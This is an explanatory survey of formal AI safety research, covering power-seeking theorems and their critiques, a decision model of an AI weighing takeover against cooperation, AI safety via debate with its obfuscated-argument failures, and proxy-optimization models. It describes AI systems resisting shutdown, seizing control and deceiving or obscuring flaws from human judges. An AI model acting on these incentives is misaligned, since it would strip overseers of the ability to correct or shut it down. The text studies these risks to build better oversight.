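Some AI researchers had dismissed the worry that AI systems would seek power as projecting human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to show that power-seeking could instead follow from the structure of an environment. They started with a Markov decision process with states and actions but no rewards, and asked what the best policy would be under different reward functions.

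Suppose a robot stands in a hallway. One action switches it off for good. Another takes it through a door that locks behind it, into a lobby from which it can enter the kitchen or the library and stay there forever. The robot receives a state's reward for every time step it spends in that state, and the reward for "off" can be high or low, like any other state's.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

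Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction turns the total into a reward per step, which stays bounded as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

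If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The lobby has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Options that the agent can use only some of the time add less power. If the robot could stay in the kitchen but had to return there after every step in the library, the kitchen's power would be about 0.58 for a very patient robot.

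For a very patient robot, the best choice depends almost entirely on where it ends up. Shutting down is optimal only if "off" has the highest of the three final rewards. This happens one time in three, so avoiding shutdown is optimal two times in three. If the door led to 99 rooms, avoiding shutdown would be optimal 99 per cent of the time. If the lobby also has a random reward, the chance that going through the door is optimal is 1/2 + γ/6, which rises with the robot's patience. It is 50 per cent when γ is 0 and only the next step counts, and 65 per cent when γ is 0.9.

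### Counting goals by swapping rewards

The two-in-three result does not require uniformly random rewards. Any three different numbers, such as 9, 5 and 1, can be assigned to "off", the kitchen and the library in six ways. The largest number goes to "off" in two of them and to a room in the other four.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the ways of rearranging the same rewards. Swapping the rewards of "off" and the kitchen turns any arrangement in which shutting down is best into one in which going to the kitchen is best. Each vote for shutdown is thus matched by a different vote against it. The arrangements that favour the library add more votes against shutdown, so shutdown loses.

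The general theorems apply the same argument whenever one part of an environment contains a relabelled copy of another. "Most" reward functions here means that at least as many arrangements favour the larger part as favour the smaller one, not that nearly all do.

In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can settle into thousands of patterns of movement. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal for an infinitely patient player to avoid immediate death, although few of them resemble the game's real score. Similarly, an agent crossing a room tends not to smash a vase straight away, because breaking it removes options. The theorems are weaker about places the agent can leave. They imply that a robot will tend not to stand forever on any particular spot, but it may well pass through that spot.

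An action that leads to more power can also be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is optimal twice as often, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. Turner's earlier work had linked power-seeking and optimality too closely. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a correction to a previous post, Turner concedes that one of the links between them was "a bit tautological", since both sides depended on the same variable.

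Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They did not prove this, and they cautioned that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

### Goals, planners and lists of states

The theorems give every arrangement of rewards equal weight, but designers do not choose goals at random. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who would rather rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 arrangements, yet the person is no more likely to commit one.

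Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The reply is fair, but it depends on how training works, which the model leaves out. It takes empirical evidence, not a count of arrangements, to establish whether training shapes a machine's goals as reliably as upbringing shaped those of Thorstad's pedestrian.

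The theorems also assume that the agent finds the best policy, however obscure, so anyone who can buy a lottery ticket counts as having the power to win, because some policy picks the right number. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two branches. The left branch leads to two final states that are easy to reach. The right branch leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action, and the number of possible actions has ten billion zeros. With uniform random rewards, a perfect planner has a power of 2/3 on the left branch and 3/4 on the right. A machine that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two hard-to-reach states, so its power on the right branch is only 1/2.

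A third assumption is that the agent can observe the whole situation and knows how everything in it works. The argument also requires one set of possibilities to match part of another exactly, and irregular chance events can easily prevent this. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' power differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent in the model therefore has little reason to prefer either state for its power. The model's clearest results concern irreversible choices, such as shutdown.

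The answer also depends on which states the modeller lists. If the robot's only possible futures are "on" and "off", random rewards favour each half the time. Dividing "on" into a kitchen and a library raises its share to two-thirds. Thorstad uses this to argue against the theorems by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of states that the robot can move among but never leave. There it does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland has five states and the only alternatives are the kitchen and the library, Dreamland contains the highest reward five times in seven.

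One could accept this result, but then designers could apparently make machines safe just by telling them about Dreamland. Alternatively, one could say that a sensible agent would value all five ways of counting sheep about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this answer but points out that it abandons the counting argument, because we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states. Turner has argued in discussion that the list of states determines which reward functions one can write down, and that the theory should reflect this. That makes sense for an engineer who has already fixed a list of states, but the claim here is about unknown future machines, for which nobody has fixed one.

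### Agents that do not plan perfectly

In a 2022 sequel, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumptions of optimal policies, full observation and a finite number of options. Their results instead require the decision procedure to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal, or some other setting, can redirect it towards many different outcomes.

The robot in the hallway shows why this is enough. Suppose it chooses among the three final states with probabilities proportional to e^(reward). With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, it picks the best state 67 per cent of the time, the middle one 24 per cent and the worst 9 per cent. Across the six possible arrangements of the rewards, "off" is the best, middle and worst state equally often, so the robot's average chance of shutting down is one in three, exactly as for the perfect planner.

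The same calculation works for a robot that tries to get as little reward as possible, and for one that ignores its rewards and picks a final state at random. Turner and Tadepalli's theorems cover agents that maximise or minimise expected utility, agents that accept any plan that is good enough, and agents that sample a few plans and take the best. Under certain assumptions, the theorems also cover agents trained by reinforcement learning, which Turner and Tadepalli illustrate with the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

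This makes the result far more robust but also changes its meaning. A robot that wanders at random ends up somewhere other than "off" two times in three because there are more such places, but it would not resist if someone reached for the switch. The worry about advanced AI is that machines will overcome obstacles to stay on, which takes competence as well as a suitable goal.

The sequel still lets goals vary freely. A 2023 extension by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar instead considers how a trained agent behaves in situations unlike those in its training. The assumption of random goals is easier to defend there because training gives less guidance, but goals that generalise badly may not generalise at random.

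### Turner's second thoughts

Turner's view of the work changed considerably. In an early online discussion, another researcher argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex, and that studying it could mislead people about real agents. Turner compared this to complaining that real cows are not spheres, and answered that a simple model is the right place to start. The researcher replied that some simple models describe a different phenomenon. AIXI, for instance, searches by brute force, which resembles intelligence only when computing power is infinite. Turner later wrote that the researcher had been right, and that ignoring the point had been a serious error.

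By the time of the sequel, Turner thought the first paper had also confused reward with the goals of a trained system. AIXI pursues reward by definition, but a trained network may not, so a theorem about most reward functions does not necessarily apply to most trained networks. Turner added disclaimers to the paper and came to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. Turner was also reluctant to publicise the sequel, for fear of reinforcing misguided ideas about machines that maximise utility.

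Other researchers had already cited the first paper for more than it proved. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a widely read survey, presents it as a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. But the survey also gives an argument that doesn't depend on random goals. Gaining power often leads to results that people reward, so training may encourage it directly. Punishing the cases that people notice may teach a system to seek power in ways they don't notice. The survey also mentions an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. Such evidence is more directly relevant to current systems than the theorems are.

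Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* finds no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity without being prompted to carry out a large-scale task. Turner is more concerned about people turning models into agents and assigning them such tasks, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power in opaque automated systems.

### Whether random agents seek power over people

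Thorstad argues that even if the theorems applied to trained systems, they would support the wrong step of the argument. Resistance to shutdown explains why people could not easily stop a machine that is already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the machine would try. Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so a machine might seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

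Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from randomly selected desires but reaches a more mixed conclusion. It finds that rational agents would be biased towards preserving their desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. If each outcome has an independent random utility between 0 and 1, the coin toss is best only 29 per cent of the time, whereas a third certain outcome would be best 33 per cent of the time, because averaging two utilities makes an extreme result less likely. An attempt to seize power that might fail leaves a lot to chance, so the second bias could even count against it.

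According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to preserve options but doubts that it leads to disempowering people. A world without independent humans offers fewer agents to interact with, and an agent may favour keeping its options without favouring making them as secure as possible. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) also disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. If so, this would remove one reason to expect the dam program in the successor problem to build only successors that share its goal.

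Gallow warns that some definitions of power make the thesis trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, for example, it is useful by definition. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a related difficulty: arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

Tarsney's paper is partly a reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). It drops the rewards paid at each step and gives random utilities to final outcomes instead. A position in this model is a set of lotteries, meaning all the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. Tarsney then compares three ways in which one position can offer more power than another:

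| The more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Is more likely to choose it |
| More in every direction, so that the other's lotteries all lie strictly inside its own | Almost certainly chooses it |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Is at least as likely to choose it, but may not be more likely |

The last row is closest to the idea in Turner's theorems, and a small example shows its weakness. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more, since its first lottery is the upward one with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped and its second is extra. But the extra lottery does not change the odds of going down, because outcome 3 has the same probability in every case, so an agent goes up if it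 prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it has the opposite preference.

Tarsney answers the objection that the results are trivial by pointing out that agents will also take risks to gain power. Suppose a weak position is worth 0.5 to an agent and a strong one 0.8, while a failed attempt to reach the strong one is worth 0. The agent should try if the chance of failure is below 37.5 per cent. With some idealisation, the results also cover survival. A surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which brings about whatever would have happened without it, and it usually has other options too.

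However, nearly every real choice opens some possibilities and closes others, so the first two rows of the table rarely apply exactly. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face, which limits how much anyone can predict without knowing the agent's final goals. Prediction becomes easier when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. On a scale from 0 for the agent's worst outcome to 1 for its best, a position that let it bring about any outcome with 99 per cent probability would be worth at least 0.99. An agent whose present position is worth 0.6 should accept up to about a 39 per cent risk of the worst outcome to reach that position.

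This is the best defence of the thesis, and it suggests that capability matters more than the early theorems implied. But it still assumes that total control leaves every outcome available. If a machine most prefers an outcome in which people remain in charge, seizing power over them rules that outcome out.

### A price for takeover

A newer model puts numbers on a machine's choice between obeying people and overpowering them. In Saklakov (2026), *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, the machine earns a reward of r for each time step it runs. While people control it, they shut it down with probability p after each step. It can instead take over, which always succeeds, costs C, and uses up one step. The two policies are worth

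cooperating: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

taking over: γr / (1 − γ) − C

so takeover is worthwhile if C is below the difference between the other terms. With r set to 1, the formulas give the following:

| γ | p | Cooperating | Taking over, before the cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
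| 0.999 | 0.01 | 91 | 999 | 908 |

The assumption that takeover always succeeds makes a large difference. In the third row, if failure left the machine with nothing, even an attempt with no other downside would need a 51 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile.

Saklakov's first proposition is that a misaligned machine has a reason to take over for almost all reward functions, with the exceptions having probability zero. The proof cites Turner and colleagues, but their theorem guarantees only that shutdown is not favoured by a majority of reward arrangements. In the hallway example, a third of the arrangements favour shutdown. The proposition also conflicts with Saklakov's own formulas, since the machine in the top row has an ordinary reward and no reason to take over, however small the penalty for doing so.

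Another theorem lets people choose whether to shut the machine down in response to its incentives, whereas the formulas above hold the probability of shutdown fixed. If the machine would gain by taking over, people should shut it down first, so Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only when takeover would make the machine worse off. This is right if the machine would gain from takeover, but if it is exactly indifferent, trust and cooperation are still best replies to each other in Saklakov's game.

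Saklakov's alignment theorem states that an aligned machine never takes over, however likely people are to shut it down. This holds by definition, because the model represents alignment as a utility penalty for takeover so large that takeover always leaves the machine worse off. The proof provides no evidence that training can produce a machine with this penalty, or that giving a machine good values would have the same effect.

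The formula for the highest worthwhile cost is more informative. A penalty of 100 would deter the machine in the third row of the table but not the more patient one below it, and the penalty needed grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A designer who relies on a penalty needs to know how far ahead the machine plans, as well as how much it dislikes taking over. Saklakov adds that checking a complex machine's incentives exactly could require an impractical amount of computation.

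## Debate with unlimited and with limited debaters

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work by advanced machines that may be too long or too difficult for people to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to look for flaws in the work. The two systems argue in front of a human judge, who only has to decide which has the better case. The original theory gave both systems unlimited computing power. Later researchers removed that assumption, but each time they had to add a new one.

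### The debate game

The judge asks a question. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Developers train both debaters to win, for example by having one model play against itself. Neither debater has to defend a lie, and both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

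Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The full case for each destination is a tree of arguments and counterarguments that is too large to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path through the tree. If both debaters always make the best available move, the end of that path gives the same verdict as the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner who could not judge a Go master's moves can still count the score at the end of the game.

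### Settling 1,024 steps with one check

Suppose a ledger opens at $5,000 and has 1,024 entries. Alice says the closing balance is $9,200, and Bob says this is wrong. The judge has time to check only one entry.

1. Alice states the balance after entry 512.
2. Bob says which half of the ledger contains an error.
3. They repeat this with the disputed half, then with half of that, until one entry is left.
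4. The judge checks that entry.

Narrowing the 1,024 entries to one takes ten exchanges, because each exchange halves them. If Alice's closing balance is wrong, there is an error in the first half if her halfway balance is also wrong, and in the second half if it is right. Bob can therefore always choose a half that starts from a correct balance and ends at a wrong one, and the last remaining entry will do the same. If Alice is right and keeps telling the truth, Bob can never reach a faulty entry.

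Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge needs to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, and Bob gives the location of a mistake. With 1,024 gates, the judge reads 13 bits: ten for the location, one for the gate's output and two for its inputs. Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit. Checking a step in a legal or scientific argument would take far longer than checking a logic gate, but the judge would still have few steps to check.

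### NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. They usually count a method as fast if its running time grows only polynomially (like n², say) with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues matched three classes of problem to three ways of supervising a machine:

| Class | What it contains | Example | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a fast method can solve | Sorting a list | A person supplies the answer |
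| NP | Problems where a fast method can check a "yes", given the right evidence | Whether a huge sudoku has a solution | A person checks an answer the machine found |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Whether the first player can force a win at Go within a set number of moves | A person judges a debate |

Each class includes the one above it. If Alice makes one statement and Bob cannot reply, debate covers NP, because the answer is "yes" exactly when some statement would convince the judge. If Bob can reply, Alice needs a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob says. Longer debates extend the pattern:

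there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … the judge accepts

where Alice chooses x₁ and x₃, and Bob chooses x₂. Theorists already knew that a polynomial number of these alternations covers all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues concluded that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for whom a perfectly played debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

With the halving method, a hundred exchanges could settle a dispute about a computation of 2^100 steps, but Alice would have to know the state of the computation halfway through. Running the whole computation at a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

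### A judge who never errs

The theorem assumes that both debaters can compute anything and always play optimally, and that the judge never makes a mistake about a small step. Random mistakes by the judge do little damage. If the judge gets any given step wrong one time in a thousand, the final check in the ledger debate fails one time in a thousand.

Systematic mistakes are much worse. Suppose the judge would wrongly approve one of the 1,024 entries, perhaps a refund with the wrong sign. Alice can put the whole error in that entry, leaving Bob with no winning reply. A judge who would assess 99.9 per cent of the entries correctly can therefore reach the wrong verdict in every debate about this ledger.

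Irving and colleagues worried particularly about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggested selecting or training better judges, or taking a majority vote. Voting helps if judges make different mistakes, but not if they all make the same one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that this remains a serious weakness.

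### Flaws that neither side can find

Limiting the debaters' computing power causes a different failure. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano repaired the rules as problems appeared. For instance, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

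They found no repair for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can locate it. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. A standard test quickly shows that it is not prime, without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and says that neither contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which without information that would let him factor the number.

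In the ledger debate, Bob could find the error by adding up the entries. Suppose instead that one of Alice's 1,024 steps is false and Bob cannot tell it from the others. He must guess which half to dispute in each of ten exchanges, so the debate reaches the false step with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Alice wins the rest of the time, and Bob would need about 710 debates like this to have an even chance of reaching the false step once. An honest debater with 1,024 true steps would win every time, so the judge would see almost the same results from both debaters.

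Barnes and Christiano thought an honest debater might explain what was suspicious about the RSA argument, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart. They also gave a general method of obfuscation. The dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. If the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 1 in 1,000. At least one subclaim is therefore almost certainly false, but the dishonest debater does not know which.

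They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. This is a much smaller class than PSPACE. It also leaves out many things that experts know, since an expert can be justifiably confident of a conclusion without being able to break the reasons into steps that a layperson could check.

### Writing out the whole argument

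Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by no longer splitting the argument into ever smaller parts. In their basic protocol, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. "Doubly efficient" means that neither the honest debater nor the judge has too much work.

For an argument with T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T × log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Bob follows the same instructions as Alice and looks for the first difference. Obfuscation fails because Alice cannot leave out any steps. To argue by trial division that RSA-2048 is prime, for example, she would have to write out more than 10^300 checks.

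People often disagree about a step, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on caffeine and learning that excludes clearly flawed ones. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

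This version also fixes a weakness that Irving and colleagues had noticed in the halving method. When a simulation involved chance, Alice could claim that a hundred coin tosses had all landed heads, and each toss would look plausible when the judge checked it alone. In the new protocol, Alice and Bob each supply a random number at every step and combine them, so Alice cannot choose the random outcomes.

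The probabilistic guarantee requires that small changes in people's answers have a limited effect on the conclusion. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result may change by at most K × δ. Arguments that need every step to hold have a large K. For example, if each of 1,000 independent steps becomes 99.9 per cent likely instead of certain, the probability that they all hold falls to about 37 per cent. The number of human answers needed to settle an objection grows as K². Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol put this number at about 20 million, although a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified in Lean uses different constants.

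The new assumption is that there is a complete argument that people could check and that is short enough to write out. The debaters must also predict human judgements accurately, and the paper leaves open what happens if those judgements are wrong on some questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short even when the version that people can check is far too long to produce. For a large piece of software, Alice might have to explain why every line works before Bob raised any objection. If she cannot, the debaters have to go back to splitting the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

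*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) takes another route, with doubly efficient protocols that need only one AI system to argue its case.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, allow the debaters to split the argument but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer to the question is "yes". Each round then works as follows:

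1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. The protocol compares Bob's earlier estimate for the claim with what these new estimates imply, and rewards Alice if she correctly predicted the direction of any difference.
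5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the next claim.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the 2018 rules, Bob would have to pick one to dispute and would be wrong nine times out of ten. Now he can say that the main claim is certainly false and that each subclaim is 90 per cent likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average of

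0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so obfuscation earns her nothing.

Bob could use the same trick against an honest Alice. If a true claim needs all twelve of its subclaims, he can call the claim false while giving each subclaim a probability of 11/12. Each of these estimates is off by only 1/12, but his verdict on the claim is completely wrong. The guarantee for honest provers therefore depends on a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong.

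For example, suppose a claim is true if more than half of twelve studies support a drug, and eight of them do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 8/2 = 4. If the claim needed all twelve studies, ρ would be 12.

The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round, so that catching Bob's inconsistency eventually outweighs anything Alice lost earlier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is ρ-stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the depth of the argument. They also proved that for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that limits her average reward to

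(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. Bob's strategy needs only moderately more computing power than Alice's, and this half of the result does not require stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject a true answer, but it does not reward false ones.

The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure in the proof requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such a strategy. Each additional subclaim also multiplies the bound on Bob's computing by more than eight, so with twelve subclaims the bound contains a factor of about 69 billion. That growth is awkward because arguments with many separate pieces of evidence are often the most stable.

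Stability also determines how much training is needed. Ignoring constants, developers need about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With three levels and twelve subclaims at each, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4. If every subclaim is essential, it is 1,728, which is no better than guessing where the flaw is.

An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects this by bounding the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong, instead of probabilities that depend on the other subclaims.

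In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the earlier version to other researchers. Beth Barnes was impressed by the formal work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The earlier definition of stability ruled out arguments in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows a larger ρ for such arguments, but the last example shows how demanding that can be. The 2025 paper suggests leaving mathematical subclaims to Lean and using debate for less precise ones.

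Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that an argument can be made stable if it has enough independent evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* stresses that the protocol cannot verify this independence. Twelve drug studies, for example, would not be independent evidence if they all used the same faulty data.

The guarantee also assumes that Bob has access to roughly the same knowledge as Alice. When a commenter asked what would happen if only Alice knew where the flaw was, Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob had no defence against. Even a full solution to obfuscation would only be part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also calls for both good human input and guarantees that training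 explores enough possible behaviours.

### What experiments have found

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. As the judge, they used a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its non-black pixels. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one. Both chose pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game, with full access to the judge. The table gives the percentage of images on which the judge reached the right answer.

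| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

In the last column, the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge, so a badly chosen lie does not explain the improvement. Unlike debaters using language, who can invent evidence, these debaters could not misreport a pixel.

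Experiments with language models began later. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three sets from 2023 and 2024, which compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer. Both human and AI judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

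*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. This fits the hypothesis that lying is harder, although a model can sincerely believe something false.

Debate's advantage may shrink as the gap between judge and debaters grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger. The 2026 paper itself reports that debate helps a weaker judge score a stronger model's answers for use in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also reports a benefit in training where AI feedback replaces human ratings.

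In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) directly trained prover-estimator debaters, but the debaters did not become reliably truthful. Both were copies of a language model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They debated multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long, and stronger models judged the final subclaims. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator learned after every round and the prover after every fifth. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

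Guan and Hou blame training's failure to reach the honest equilibrium on a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that small scale alone does not explain it. Their evidence for this is limited, because the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. The theory also requires training the estimator to minimise the prover's reward, but they trained it to match the stronger models' verdicts on subclaims. The result still shows that training may not reach an honest equilibrium even when one exists in theory.

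In the discussion with Barnes, Irving said that most studies since 2018 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted future studies to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested the judges more directly. It reports five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 with AI judges, all using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The researchers controlled for judges already knowing the answers. People improved their judgements after the debates, while the weaker AI judges did not. This is encouraging for human oversight, but it is a problem for Irving and colleagues' 2018 suggestion to save human effort by training models to predict human verdicts and letting them judge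 most of the debates.

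## Models of a flawed goal pursued to the extreme

Developers who train an AI system to win debates want true answers, and they use the judge's verdict as a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what people want that may leave out part of it. Schools use test scores in the same way, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* describes at least four mechanisms behind the law and notes that their importance depends on how much power people put into optimizing the proxy. AI safety researchers worry that if a machine had enough of this power, a small omission in its goal could lead to disaster.

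### Features that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this worry into a model. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people value. Human utility and a cost function both rise with every feature, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Each feature has a lowest possible value. People can describe only some of the features to a robot, so they give it a proxy utility function that rises with those features and does not depend on the rest. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

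Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and a state is feasible if

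2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best state has both features at 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose that both start at 3 and that people can measure only happiness, so the robot maximises x.

| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the robot can use spare resources, so true utility rises. After that, more happiness means less beauty, and adding the last quarter unit of happiness reduces beauty by two units.

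The robot reduces beauty because resources are limited, not because it is hostile to beauty or has false beliefs about it. If happiness and beauty drew on separate resources, the robot would use up the first supply and have no reason to touch the second. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that resource use rises with every feature, so the robot can always cut one feature to free resources for another. *Constructing Goodhart* similarly argues, but informally, that if people have already made every improvement that requires no tradeoff, pushing any one objective further has to harm another.

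### How bad the loss can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a second theorem, which gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Optimizing any incomplete proxy can push utility below any level, provided that a feature the proxy leaves out can fall far enough, if and only if a certain set of states is compact for every chosen level of utility. The set contains all states that are within the resource limit and give people at least the chosen level of utility, ignoring the lower limits on features. Compactness roughly means that going far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or makes the world worse than the chosen level.

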